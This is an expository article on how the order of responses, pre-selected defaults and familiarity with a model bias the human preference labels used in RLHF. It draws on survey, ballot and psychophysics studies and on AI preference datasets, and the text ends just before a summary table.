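# Order, default and incumbency effects in human preference labels for model training

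## What a preference label records and how presentation can change it

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a person judged better. Companies that build language models collect these labels in large numbers and train on them, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They use this method because almost anyone can read two answers and pick the better one, even though nobody can write a formula for a good answer. The person who picks, called the rater, may be a paid annotator or a chatbot user who is shown two answers instead of one. Developers now also train on labels from AI judges and on tasks with checkable answers, but human preference labels remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues note in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026).

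A labelling screen has to put one response on top, on the left, or earlier in time, and give each response a button or key. One response may also come from a model the rater already knows. Any of these can change which response the rater picks. On the standard account of rational choice, which *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) sets out, neither the order of the alternatives nor their names should affect the choice. Anyone who trains on a preference label assumes that it reflects the two texts, and the usual training procedure has no step to correct for these effects.

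### From the screen to the reward model

In *Instructions and Alignment (II)*, O'Connor (2025) shows adapted versions of two rows of preference data from Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset. In one, a user asks what malaria is. One response quotes a definition from a public health agency, and the other reads "I don't know what malaria is." In the other row, a user asks whether garlic helps with colds. One response says that it can help but may make you stink, and the other suggests that garlic may be among the best natural antibiotics and so would probably help. Most raters would easily choose between the malaria responses, but the garlic pair is much closer.

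Each row in a preference dataset starts with a prompt, for which a model generates two responses. The rater sees both on a screen, reads all or part of them, and picks one. The software then records the prompt, the picked response as "chosen" and the other as "rejected". "Chosen" means only better than the alternative on the screen. Both responses may be wrong, or both right, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF.

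Rating screens vary more than the rows of data they produce. Lambert shows an early Anthropic interface in which the rater picks between two candidate replies at the end of a conversation, a ChatGPT screen that offers an ordinary user two completions, and the public comparison site Arena, which has a button for a tie. On some screens, raters also record the strength of their preference on a scale of five or eight points, though developers have commonly reduced the answer to a binary signal before training. On others, raters rank the responses, and a ranking of four yields six rows, one for every pair. The rows usually omit the layout of the screen, unless somebody has added a field for position. Lambert also says that researchers have not studied well how small changes to an interface affect what people do with it.

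The developer then trains a reward model on these rows. This is typically a language model with its output layer replaced by one that gives a single number, the score for a response. The language model that the developer wants to improve produces responses, the reward model scores them in place of the raters, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. No rater sees most of these responses. Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the chosen and rejected responses but relies on the same formula for turning scores into choices.

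### Scores, log-odds and the loss

The formula is the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, although Ernst Zermelo had proposed it in 1929, as Cattelan (2012) records in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*. It gives each response i a score r_i and sets the probability that i beats j at

P(i beats j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The difference r_i − r_j is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability that response i wins. Response i wins 50% of the time when the difference is 0, 52.5% when it is 0.1, 62% when it is 0.5, and 82% when it is 1.5. Negative values are symmetric, so at −0.5 response i wins 38% of the time. The reward gap, written Δ, is the difference between the true scores of two responses.

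The probability that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding ten to every score changes none of the probabilities, so the scores have no natural zero, and a rater who likes both responses can give the same label as a rater who dislikes both.

Nobody observes the scores, only the picks, so training has to work backwards. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, derives the usual loss in a few steps. Start with the probability that the Bradley-Terry model assigns to the label the rater gave, which is σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). Training should make that probability large across the whole dataset, so take its logarithm and average over the rows. Then flip the sign, because the software minimises. For one row the result is

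loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

If the reward model gives both malaria responses the same score, the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.20 if the chosen response scores 1.5 higher and rises to 1.70 if it scores 1.5 lower. Each training step raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's, weighted by one minus the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. This weight is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.18 when the chosen response already scores 1.5 higher, and 0.82 when it scores 1.5 lower, so labels that contradict the current scores get the most weight.

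The formula contains only two scores, with no term for which response was on top, which key accepted it or which model the rater had been using all week. If a rater picked the top response partly because it was on top, training with this loss still treats the choice as due entirely to the text. Statisticians met the same problem long ago in sport, where the home team has an advantage unrelated to which team is better. Cattelan's review handles it by adding a term to the model for that comparison. Commonly used reward models leave out presentation order, but a term for it, γ, can be added in the same way, as in the Davidson-Beaver model that Wickelmaier (2009) presents in *Multi-Attribute Probabilistic Choice Models*.

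### Order, default and incumbency effects

An **order effect** is a change in a response's chance of being preferred caused by its position. For example, the garlic answer with the joke might win more often in the left column of a screen than in the right, even though the text is identical. γ measures the effect in log-odds, and is positive when the response in the first position gains and negative when the second does. Primacy is an advantage for the option a person reads first, and recency is an advantage for the one read last.

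"First" can mean a place on the screen (top or left) or earlier in time, and datasets often don't distinguish between them. Copilot Arena, a code editor plug-in that Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Copilot Arena*, stacks two code suggestions vertically and waits until both are ready before it displays either, so "first" can only mean top. In a chat window where a user reads one answer, asks for another and then says which was better, "first" means earlier, and the user may be comparing the text on the screen with a memory. The two kinds of order usually go together because people tend to read from the top down, but a rater who can see both responses can go back and forth between them. A reader can't tell which kind of order a field refers to if it just reads "response A".

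A **default effect** is an advantage for the response that is pre-selected or takes the least effort to choose. For example, a form may open with response A already selected, so a rater who only clicks "submit" votes for A. In a milder case, Copilot Arena users press Tab to accept the top suggestion but Shift and Tab together to accept the bottom one. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) reuses the Copilot Arena logs but keeps only the records in which the user accepted the bottom suggestion, because people may accept the top one with hardly a look at the other. This filter removes careless Tab presses, but it also removes every careful choice of the top suggestion, so the bottom suggestion wins in all the remaining records.

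An **incumbency effect** is an advantage for the response that is familiar, came earlier or is already in use. Suppose a company shows its users an answer from the current model beside one from a candidate replacement, under the headings "current" and "new". Removing the headings may not be enough to remove the effect, since a regular user can recognise the old model's layout and tone. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's term "status quo" covers both doing nothing and keeping to a current or previous decision, so it includes both default and incumbency effects. It is useful to separate the two in labelling because giving the responses equally easy keys to press removes the difference in effort but not the difference in familiarity.

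Incumbency is also the hardest of these effects to call an error. A user who has learned where the current model puts the important part of its answer benefits from that knowledge, so a preference for the familiar layout may partly reflect quality, whereas appearing on the left does not make a response better.

One screen can produce all three effects if it shows the current model's answer on top, lets Tab accept it, and places the candidate's answer underneath with a more awkward shortcut. If the effects add up in log-odds, the chance that the top answer wins is σ(Δ + order + default + incumbency), where Δ is its advantage in quality. If the two answers are equally good and each effect adds 0.2, the current model wins 65% of the comparisons. It would also win 65% if order alone added 0.6 and the other effects were zero, or if all three effects were zero and it were the better model by 0.6.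 Collecting more labels from this screen cannot distinguish these cases because position always goes together with the source of the response, a problem called confounded order.

Chi and colleagues randomise which model's suggestion goes on top, which separates the effect of position from the effect of the model. However, the Tab key still accepts the top suggestion, so any advantage for that suggestion in their data combines order and default effects in unknown proportions. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's experiments, outside AI, had a similar problem because they always listed the status quo option first in the versions of their questions that had one.

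### Why near-ties are most exposed

A near-tie is a pair of responses whose reward gap is close to zero. Near-ties are common because developers prefer to collect labels on responses from the model they are training or its close relatives, and two samples from one model are often similar. For example, the two ChatGPT completions that Lambert reproduces were very close in content. Two quite different responses can also be a near-tie when each is better in some respect and the rater has no settled way to weigh their strengths. If the screen has no tie button, the rater still has to pick one.

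Suppose that presentation adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the top response. The effect on the percentages depends on where the pair started:

| Reward gap in favour of the top response | Wins without the effect | Wins with the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 62% |
| 1.5 | 82% | 88% |
| 3 | 95% | 97% |

The same push changes the win rate by twelve percentage points at a tie but by only about two when the gap is wide, because σ is S-shaped and steepest in the middle. A constant push can reverse the majority verdict only when it is larger than the gap, so reversals happen at near-ties. If the bottom response is better by 0.3, it should win 57% of the time, but a push of 0.5 against it lowers that to 45%, and most labels then favour the worse response. If it is better by 1.5, the same push lowers its win rate from 82% to 73%, so it still wins most comparisons.

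The analysis so far assumes a rater who compares the two responses and is swayed by position. A rater who accepts the top response by pressing Tab without reading distorts the labels differently. Suppose one label in ten is made this way, and the bottom response is much better, by 3 in log-odds. The top response should win about 5% of the time but instead wins 14%. When the two responses are equally good, the same behavior raises the top response's win rate only from 50% to 55%. Wrong labels on easy pairs, such as the malaria example, are therefore a reason to suspect skipped reading. Even then, the majority verdict changes only for pairs that were already close.

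### Directed bias and random inconsistency

People give different answers to the same question on different days, and some of this inconsistency does little harm. If a rater accidentally selects the response they didn't intend on one label in ten, regardless of which response is shown on top, a response that should win 82% of the time wins about 75%, and an exact tie stays at 50%. These slips narrow the gap without favouring either response, so with enough labels the better one still comes out ahead. Ghafouri and colleagues also defend training on some real inconsistency. A rater who prefers A to B in three contexts out of four has a weak preference for A, and the labels can reasonably reflect that. They distinguish this from variation that follows surface wording or presentation order, which the model should not learn.

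The second kind of bias has a direction, so collecting more labels makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias. For example, two equally good responses should each get 50% of the votes. If the same one is always shown on top, and that position adds 0.5 to its log-odds of being chosen, a hundred raters will give it about 62% of their votes, give or take ten points. With ten thousand raters, the figure will still be about 62%, give or take one point.

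A position effect can look like random noise in a dataset. If a rater picks the top response, and picks the top one again after the texts are swapped, she has chosen a different text in the same position. Someone who checks only whether she chose the same text twice will attribute the change to noise. Tsai and Böckenholt, in *On the importance of distinguishing between within- and between-subject effects*, criticize the same assumption in statistics, where most models of paired comparisons treat inconsistent choices as independent random errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reviews work on annotator disagreement and also finds that variation between labels often has structure.

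A tendency to choose the response at the top of the screen favors a particular model or style of answer only when responses of that kind usually appear there.

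## When people favour the first or the last option in surveys, ballots and experiments

People who read a long list tend to favour the options near the top (primacy), while people who hear two options over the telephone slightly favour the second (recency). There is less evidence, and it is less consistent, for two texts on one screen, the layout closest to a preference label. Schwarz, Hippler and Noelle-Neumann (1992), in *A Cognitive Model of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, described the conditions that produce primacy or recency as "not well specified". Larger studies have since clarified these conditions somewhat, mostly for surveys and elections.

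### Choosing between identical objects

If the options are identical, the reward gap is zero, and any consistent preference must come from the presentation. In the 1970s the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson put four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, by Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, reports that the pairs received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices, from left to right. When asked to explain their choice, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Raters' own accounts are therefore a poor test of whether the layout influenced them.

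Nisbett and Wilson guessed that shoppers hold off on the first garments they see in case a later one is better. That would make the preference for the rightmost garment a recency effect, but the rightmost object may also be the easiest to reach. In an earlier experiment that Nakajima and colleagues describe, a blood-pressure cuff on one arm influenced which hand participants used to take goods from a shelf. Those who used their right hand took 62% of their items from the rightmost of four rows, and those who used their left took 63% from the leftmost. This looks more like a default effect than an order effect, because the end they favoured depended on the hand they used rather than on reading order.

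The direction also varies between places. In Japanese supermarkets, when a product filled two rows, Nakajima and colleagues counted 738 items missing from the right-hand row and 620 from the left, a split of 54% to 46%. The Californian study they were trying to replicate had found a preference for the middle rows. *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation* (Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues, 2006) reports a preference for the rightmost object only in one specific spatial arrangement. The stocking result is good evidence that position can decide a choice between equal options, but it is a weak guide to which side of a screen people will favour.

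### Reading a list and hearing a question

Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, argued that whether people favour the early or the late options depends on whether they read the options or hear them. Someone who reads a list on a card thinks hardest about the early options, because by the later ones their mind is occupied with thoughts about the others. They may also stop at the first option that seems good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. Both should favour the early options (primacy). Someone who listens to an interviewer has no time to think about the first option before hearing the second. The last option is followed by the longest pause and gets the most thought, which should favour the late options (recency).

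Krosnick and Alwin tested how order affects choices from a written list, using the 1984 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults. Respondents read a card listing thirteen qualities in a child and chose the three most desirable. About two-thirds saw the usual order and the rest saw the reverse. "Has good manners" was chosen by 26% of respondents when it was first on the card and 10% when it was last, and its overall ranking fell from fifth to eleventh. Honesty lost 17 percentage points when it moved from third to eleventh on the card. Qualities near the middle barely changed position, and their popularity stayed about the same.

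For several qualities, the effect was larger among people with less schooling and smaller vocabularies, as we would expect from satisficing if these people find the task harder. People were not assigned to the two orders purely at random, and the group with the usual order was better educated. Krosnick and Alwin think this probably made the measured effect smaller.

Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, analysed 548 experiments from Gallup telephone surveys, with an average of 853 people in each. Every question had two possible answers, and about half the respondents, chosen at random, heard them in the opposite order. On average, an answer gained 2.2 percentage points when it came last instead of first. This advantage for the last answer, called a recency effect, was statistically significant in 19% of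 the experiments. An advantage for the first answer, called a primacy effect, was significant in only 2%.

For two equally popular answers, a shift of 2.2 points means that the first one wins 48.9% of the time, so γ is about −0.04. The average effect is small, but it varied considerably. Recency was 1.9 points stronger when the answers were complete sentences than when they were single words, and it was also stronger when the question was hard to understand. It averaged 2.9 points among people who had not finished high school and 0.6 among those with some college education. It also grew by about 0.03 points per earlier question, although this trend was absent among experiments with twenty or fewer earlier questions. A paid annotator may label many more than twenty pairs in a sitting.

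Question wording also affected recency. Some questions seem complete before the interviewer reads any options, such as "How do you feel about President Bill Clinton?" followed by "Is he trustworthy or dangerous?" These produced 1.5 points less recency than questions with a phrase like "which of the following", which signals that people should wait for the options. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people who start forming an answer early are less influenced by the last option they hear.

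### Randomised ballots

In elections, people choose from a written list and the choice has consequences. Until 1975, most statewide ballots in California listed the incumbent first. The state's Supreme Court struck down that rule, and officials have since drawn the alphabet in random order before each election. They list the candidates in that alphabetical order in the first of 80 districts, then move the top name to the bottom in each following district.

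Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, used the ballot-order lottery to study 473 candidates in elections from 1978 to 2002. In general elections, being listed first had no detectable effect for the major parties. The estimates were 0.05 percentage points for Democrats and −0.06 for Republicans, with standard errors of about half a point. In primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party, Democrats gained 1.9 points from being listed first and Republicans gained 2.2. In contests for the one nonpartisan office, candidates listed first gained 2.0 points in general elections and 3.4 in primaries. The advantage grew roughly in line with the number of candidates, and Ho and Imai found little evidence that being listed last or in the middle helped.

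Order effects are again largest when the options are nearly tied, as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. Party loyalty gives voters a strong preference between candidates in a general election, but candidates in a primary share a party label, so ballot order matters more.

Ho and Imai also explain why an earlier study estimated that George W. Bush gained 9.5 points from being listed first instead of last on California ballots in 2000. The districts that listed him first happened to have more registered Republicans. Voters had registered before the election, so the ballot could not have caused that difference. California set the order of candidates with a single lottery followed by a fixed rotation, which confounded position with geography. When Ho and Imai used every district by comparing first place with all other places, the estimate fell to about one point and they could no longer distinguish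 it from zero. A labelling team that randomises the order of responses once per batch, instead of once per pair, risks the same mistake.

More recent elections show a similar effect. Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard (2025), in *Alphabet Soup*, studied more than 29,000 Californian local elections between 1995 and 2021. Candidates listed first averaged 33% of the vote and the others 23%, but much of this gap arises because races with fewer candidates have both higher vote shares and a larger proportion of candidates listed first. After adjusting for the number of candidates, they estimated that being listed first added 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points of vote share, enough to make a candidate about five percentage points more likely to win. The gain was largest for offices that attract little attention, such as treasurer and clerk, and was not statistically significant for mayors.

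### Two answers or eight

Of these studies, *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman, 2018) is the closest to preference labelling. The researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to choose the most correct answer to each of ten questions. The questions came from a Stack Exchange forum for English learners, where users post answers and vote on them. Each question came with either its two oldest or its eight oldest answers, in an order shuffled for each worker.

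The first version of the experiment, which yielded usable data from 270 workers, showed only the text of the answers. Workers favoured the top answers when shown eight, but when shown two they chose the last more often than the first, a difference far too large to be chance (p < 10⁻⁶). Burghardt and colleagues have no explanation for the reversal and leave it to future work.

In the second version, another 228 workers saw a score beside each answer. The instructions described it as the number of people who had chosen that answer before, but the software generated the scores at random and sorted the answers by them. This time workers favoured the top answer even when there were only two, choosing it 58% of the time. With eight answers, 68% of choices went to the top four. At any given position, a higher score made no significant difference. Burghardt and colleagues suggest that workers trusted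 the top of the list because they thought the answers were ranked by popularity and that the more popular ones were better. A rater who suspects that the stronger model usually appears on the left might favour the left-hand answer in the same way.

Burghardt and colleagues also analysed votes from Stack Exchange itself. Before August 2009, the network listed answers with equal scores from oldest to newest, and from then on it put them in random order. Using votes for one of two tied answers on Stack Overflow, the network's largest site, which covers programming, they compared how often the older answer won under each rule. The older answer was up to 30% more likely to win when it always came first than when the order was random.

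The 30% is a relative increase. When a page had fifteen answers, the older of the tied pair won about 35% of the votes under random order and about 45% when it always came first. Random order puts it first half the time, so it must have won about 25% when it came second. This is enough to separate position from everything else about the answer. If Δ is the older answer's advantage apart from order, then

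- when it comes first, Δ + γ = log(0.45 / 0.55) = −0.20;
- when it comes second, Δ − γ = log(0.25 / 0.75) = −1.10.

Half the difference between the two lines gives γ = 0.45, and their average gives Δ = −0.65. The older answer was less popular, and being listed first offset about two-thirds of its disadvantage. This γ is ten times the size of the telephone effect and has the opposite sign.

It is also close to the largest effect on the site, because the advantage of first place grew with the number of answers on the page. The paid workers preferred the last of two answers, but Burghardt and colleagues do not report the same for voters on Stack Overflow. Workers had to choose one answer before moving on, whereas visitors to the site saw real scores and could vote for the first good answer without reading the other. A rater told to compare two responses is in a position more like the worker's,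 which is a reason to take the two-answer reversal seriously even though it comes from one experiment.

### What could cause the effects

Satisficing explains the results for long lists well. In Ho and Imai's account, a voter reads on only while the likely benefit of considering another candidate is worth the effort. The advantage of the top position should then grow with the number of options and the difficulty of judging them, as it did on ballots and on Stack Overflow. Satisficing cannot explain why workers preferred the last of two short answers, since anyone who stopped early would have taken the first. It may still affect choices between long AI responses, because reading even the second of two can take real effort.

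People may also choose whatever they look at most. Burghardt and colleagues recorded mouse movements as a rough measure of attention, and workers tended to choose the answers on which the mouse spent longer. But when the screen showed no scores, the mouse passed over answers at every position about equally often, and with eight answers, workers still chose the top ones more often. A model in which an answer's chance of being chosen is proportional to its share of mouse time predicted a weaker position effect than the one observed. However, with eight answers, about 40% of votes went to an answer that the mouse had touched for less than a hundredth of a second, and they left these votes out of the comparison with the model. People may also linger over an answer because they already prefer it.

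People remember the first and last options in a long spoken list best, so they should choose those options more often. Krosnick and Alwin considered memory irrelevant when the list is short or the options stay in view. Memory should therefore matter little when a rater can see both responses, and more in a chat window where the first response has scrolled off the screen.

Some experiments that present options one after another find a preference for the last option, and others find one for the first. In *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, two monkeys chose less accurately when offers came in sequence, and both favoured the second offer. In *Human Decision Making Based on Variations in Internal Noise*, 17 people heard three identical sounds in a row and had to pick one. They chose the first 38% of the time, the second 34% and the third 29%, so people do not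 always favour the last option they hear. These listeners also switched answers from one trial to the next more often than chance would predict. A rater with the same habit would pick the left-hand response partly because she had picked the right-hand one last time.

The last explanation is that people guess when they cannot decide, and their guesses lean towards one position. It comes from laboratory tasks in which a faint signal appears in one of two time intervals and the observer has to say which. Accuracy often depends on whether the signal came first or second, which is called interval bias. In *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks*, García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana reanalysed published data and concluded that the bias is strong and common. The usual account is that observers demand slightly more evidence, by a constant amount, for one answer than for the other. In *The difference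 model with guessing explains interval bias*, they propose instead that observers guess when the difference between the intervals is too small for them to tell which was stronger.

Applied to labels, the model says that

P(first wins) = P(rater clearly prefers the first) + g × P(rater is undecided),

where g is the chance that an undecided rater guesses the first response. Suppose that raters are undecided on 30% of exact ties and guess "first" 70% of the time. The first response then wins 35% + 0.7 × 30% = 56% of ties. A constant γ of 0.24 gives the same figure. The two accounts also stay close together away from the tie, if the noise in raters' judgements has the shape that the Bradley-Terry model assumes:

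| Reward gap in favour of the first response | Points gained from biased guessing | Points gained from a constant γ of 0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 1.5 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Telling these columns apart would take a very large number of forced choices. The two causes need different remedies, because biased guesses contain no information about quality, whereas judgements shifted by a constant push still do. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017), in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, argue that a third answer for "undecided" should separate the two. If guessing is the cause, adding a tie button should remove most of the order effect. If the effect remains among raters who had the button and did not use it, position must be changing how good the responses seem.

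### Order in ordinary data annotation

The order of questions also changes labels when annotators judge one text at a time. Beck and colleagues asked annotators whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) reports that annotators marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when the hate speech question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

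Kern and colleagues then ran a larger experiment, randomly assigning 917 annotators to five versions of the same task on 3,000 tweets. With both questions on one screen, annotators marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech. This rose to 33.5% when they judged a whole batch for hate speech before going through it again for offensive language. The share marked offensive ranged from 51.6% to 59.0% across the five versions. The team trained a separate set of classifiers on the labels from each version, and the classifiers differed in accuracy and in their predictions for new tweets.

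### Predicting the direction

The table gives the most likely direction for each layout. The second row covers the usual labelling screen, and the last row covers a chat in which one response follows another.

| Number of options | Read or heard | Display | Likely direction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Read | All at once | First | Strong: Krosnick and Alwin; Ho and Imai; Burghardt and colleagues |
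| Two | Read | Both at once | Uncertain: last in one experiment, but first if raters think the order reflects quality | Limited: Burghardt and colleagues |
| Two | Heard | One after the other | Last, by a small margin | Strong for telephone surveys: Holbrook and colleagues |
| Many | Heard | One after another | Last in theory, but first in an experiment with three sounds | Weak: Krosnick and Alwin; *Human Decision Making Based on Variations in Internal Noise* |
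| Two | Read | One after the other | Possibly last | Very weak, by analogy with monkeys' choices: *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* |

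## How large order effects are in comparisons of AI responses

When people compare AI responses, order usually shifts their choices by a few percentage points, and where the shift has a clear direction it tends to favour the second response. The evidence is thin because few researchers have set out to measure the effect, and some of the published figures come from datasets in which a response's position may be correlated with the model that wrote it.

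### Imbalances in released datasets

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes human preference labels that Nvidia released in October 2024. Three to five annotators judged each pair on a scale from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to +3 (Response 2 is much better), with no option for a tie. For each pair, the team averaged the three labels that agreed best and rounded the result, which gave a zero for 22% of pairs. Response 2 won 41.6% of all pairs and Response 1 won 36.5%, a difference of 5.1 points. Excluding the zeros, Response 1 won 46.7%, or −0.13 in log-odds. About 7,100 pairs had a winner, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

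Wang and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Annotators may have a recency bias, where the response they see later makes a stronger impression, or stronger models may have written Response 2 more often. Since order may be confounded with the model, we cannot separate the two causes using the overall split alone. If the models in the two slots were equally good, γ is −0.13. If order had no effect, the models in the second slot were better by 0.13. If those models were better by 0.33, γ is +0.20, which means annotators were biased towards the first response.

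The dataset also contains a helpfulness score for each response, which annotators gave before they chose between the two. Response 2 had the higher score in 39.3% of pairs and Response 1 in 33.9%, almost the same imbalance. The scores can't confirm the explanation based on stronger models, because annotators had both responses in front of them when they scored each one, so order could have influenced the scores as well.

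Slight preferences account for 3.7 points of Response 2's 5.1-point lead. It led by 18.5% to 14.8% among "slightly better" verdicts and by only 23.1% to 21.7% among stronger ones. If stronger models had filled the second slot, its lead should be at least as large among strong preferences as among slight ones. Undecided annotators who had no tie option and tended to guess "second" would produce this pattern, but so would models in the second slot that were often slightly better and seldom much better. Distinguishing these explanations would require randomly swapping the responses or a record of which model filled which slot.

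Nvidia's later and larger dataset weakens the case for a simple recency bias. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports on 40,476 pairs of responses from 17 models, which annotators judged on the same scale. The mean preference over the whole dataset is −0.003, but only because subsets with opposite leanings cancel out. The mean leans towards the second response for general prompts (+0.030), science and mathematics (+0.023), and languages other than English (+0.042), but towards the first for code (−0.128). The code figure is more than six standard errors from zero and corresponds to a lead of about six percentage points for Response 1, if the imbalance is similar for slight and strong preferences.

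Scale AI supplied the annotators for the general, science and code subsets, although the code annotators had to be experienced software engineers. A fixed preference for the later response cannot explain why the order effect changes direction. The effect would change direction if the better coding models happened to appear more often as Response 1. Satisficing, or stopping at the first response that seems good enough, is another possible explanation, because the code responses were the longest, averaging 2,101 characters.

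*HelpSteer3-Preference* gives the same two possible causes as its predecessor and describes the position bias as low because each mean is small compared with its standard deviation of about 2. This is weak evidence of low bias, because the standard deviation measures how much verdicts vary from pair to pair, and when they vary a lot, the mean can be relatively small despite a real imbalance. In the 2024 dataset, the mean was only 0.065 despite the 5.1-point difference.

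Randomising the order does not help if the pairs people see are still unbalanced. *PerSo* (2026), which tests how well language models understand persuasion, asked models and people to choose between two persuaders. *PerSo* randomised the order, but the correct answer came second in most of the cases people saw. The paper therefore warns that the human choices partly reflect correctness.

### One response after another

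Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, separated the effect of position from that of content by counterbalancing the order of responses. They took 100 prompts, each with two responses, from an existing collection of conversations between people and language models. Each participant either read the responses as text or heard a synthetic voice speak them, always one after the other. After exclusions, 94 raters remained, most of whom rated the responses to 20 prompts on a slider that ran from 1 to 100 but showed no numbers.

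Broukhim and colleagues found that raters scored an audio response about 2.6 points lower when it came first (95% interval 0.6 to 4.7). This recency effect can't be due to better responses in the second position because each response appeared in both positions. The estimated effect was about half a point larger for text, but the interval for the difference runs from 3.4 points more recency in text to 2.4 points less. Although the researchers detected no difference between text and audio, a sizeable one in either direction remains possible.

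A further experiment with 48 raters used three other voices, and the recency effect did not differ detectably between them. Letting raters replay the audio did not remove the effect. In 23% of the audio trials, the rater went back to the first clip after hearing the second, yet the second clip still scored higher on average.

The effect is small compared with the score gap between a preferred response and its alternative. When raters named a winner, its score was higher by an average of 28 points in audio and 42 in text. When they declared a tie, the two scores still differed by three or four points. An order effect of 2.6 points will rarely change a clear preference, though it could decide a near-tie. The published ratings don't include the share of choices that went to each position, so they can't be converted to log-odds.

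*Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences* (Huang, Novack and colleagues, 2025) found a bias in the same direction when people judged the musicality of computer-generated music. Nine annotators compared pairs of recordings for musicality and for audio fidelity. Both recordings were on one page, but annotators could listen to only one at a time, so this was also a comparison in sequence. The order of the models was random for each pair, and annotators could declare a tie. In the musicality comparisons that had a winner, they chose the second recording 52.4% of the time (p = 0.03). There was no significant bias for fidelity.

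This is weaker evidence than the speech study. The musicality result would not stay significant after a standard correction for testing two questions. The test also treats every judgement as independent, although individual annotators contributed up to 16% of them. One or two people with a strong habit could therefore produce much of the imbalance.

### Two responses on one screen

Most preference labels come from screens that show both responses together. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) tested for position effects in 21,690 comparisons of answers in ten Indian languages. Raters worked on smartphones and chose A, B or a tie, and the verdict on each pair was the majority vote of three raters. The researchers repeated 10% of the original comparisons with the responses swapped, about 1,970 in all, ranging from 132 in Marathi to 380 in Hindi. On average, more than 90% of the human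 verdicts stayed with the same response after the order was swapped.

Watts and colleagues conclude that position bias is very low. Their test shows that most people don't simply pick the top answer, but up to 10% of verdicts could still follow position. Suppose 90% of pairs have the same winner in both orders, and in the other 10% whichever response comes first wins. The first response then wins 55% of all comparisons, or +0.20 in log-odds. If the second always won those pairs, the figure would be −0.20. Either effect would be larger than the whole imbalance in *HelpSteer2-Preference*.

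The true effect is probably smaller, because some verdicts change only because people are inconsistent. The researchers also saw no particular lean towards A or B when each model appeared equally often in both positions. However, this result doesn't rule out position effects that cancel out, such as when some raters favour the first response and others the second.

Two features of the design make the verdicts look steadier than ordinary preference labels. First, each verdict is the majority of three raters, which is more stable than one rater's choice. If each rater picks the better response 90% of the time, a single rater's verdicts match across two showings 82% of the time, while the majority's match 95% of the time. Second, the researchers compared every model with every other, so many pairs set a strong model against one that can barely write the language, and position can hardly change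 those verdicts. A developer who collects one label per pair on two samples from the same model should expect less consistency.

The largest sample comes from public votes. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a French government website where anyone can enter a prompt, see responses from two unnamed models side by side and vote for one. Voters need no account and receive no payment. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 French-language votes with a clear winner from the site's July 2026 release. Model A won 49.94% of them, which is not significantly different from half (p = 0.67). Its share was close to 50% whether the site picked the models at random (49.9%), the user chose them (50.1%), or the site paired a large model with a small one (49.6%).

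If "model A" always means the response on the left, an average order effect of even 0.02 in log-odds is very unlikely. A typical difference in the amount of bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning, or 0.17 in log-odds. But Zilinskas and colleagues describe the even split between A and B as consistent with the "balanced construction" of the release. If the publishers shuffled the labels after people voted, the split would be even regardless of whether voters favored one side.

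Some researchers shuffle the labels in this way. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, combined three collections of human preferences and randomly labeled one response in each pair A and the other B. After this shuffling, A wins about half the time even if every rater chose the left-hand response. An even split is therefore evidence about order effects only if the labels still record the responses' original positions.

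An older study of images, outside AI, gives a cleaner measurement for side-by-side displays. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) reanalyses an experiment in which people saw each pair of images twice, with left and right exchanged. The estimate of the order effect, γ, is −0.001, with a 95% interval from −0.054 to 0.056. According to the paper, exchanging the positions controlled the order effect. However, the exchange only lets the analyst measure a preference for one side separately from the quality of the images. It does not remove that preference, which was close to zero in this experiment. People can take in two images almost at once, so the effect may be different for long texts.

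### The measurements together

In this table, a negative number means that the second response benefited from the order. The log-odds are calculated from the share of wins among comparisons that had a winner, except for the images, where the source estimates γ directly.

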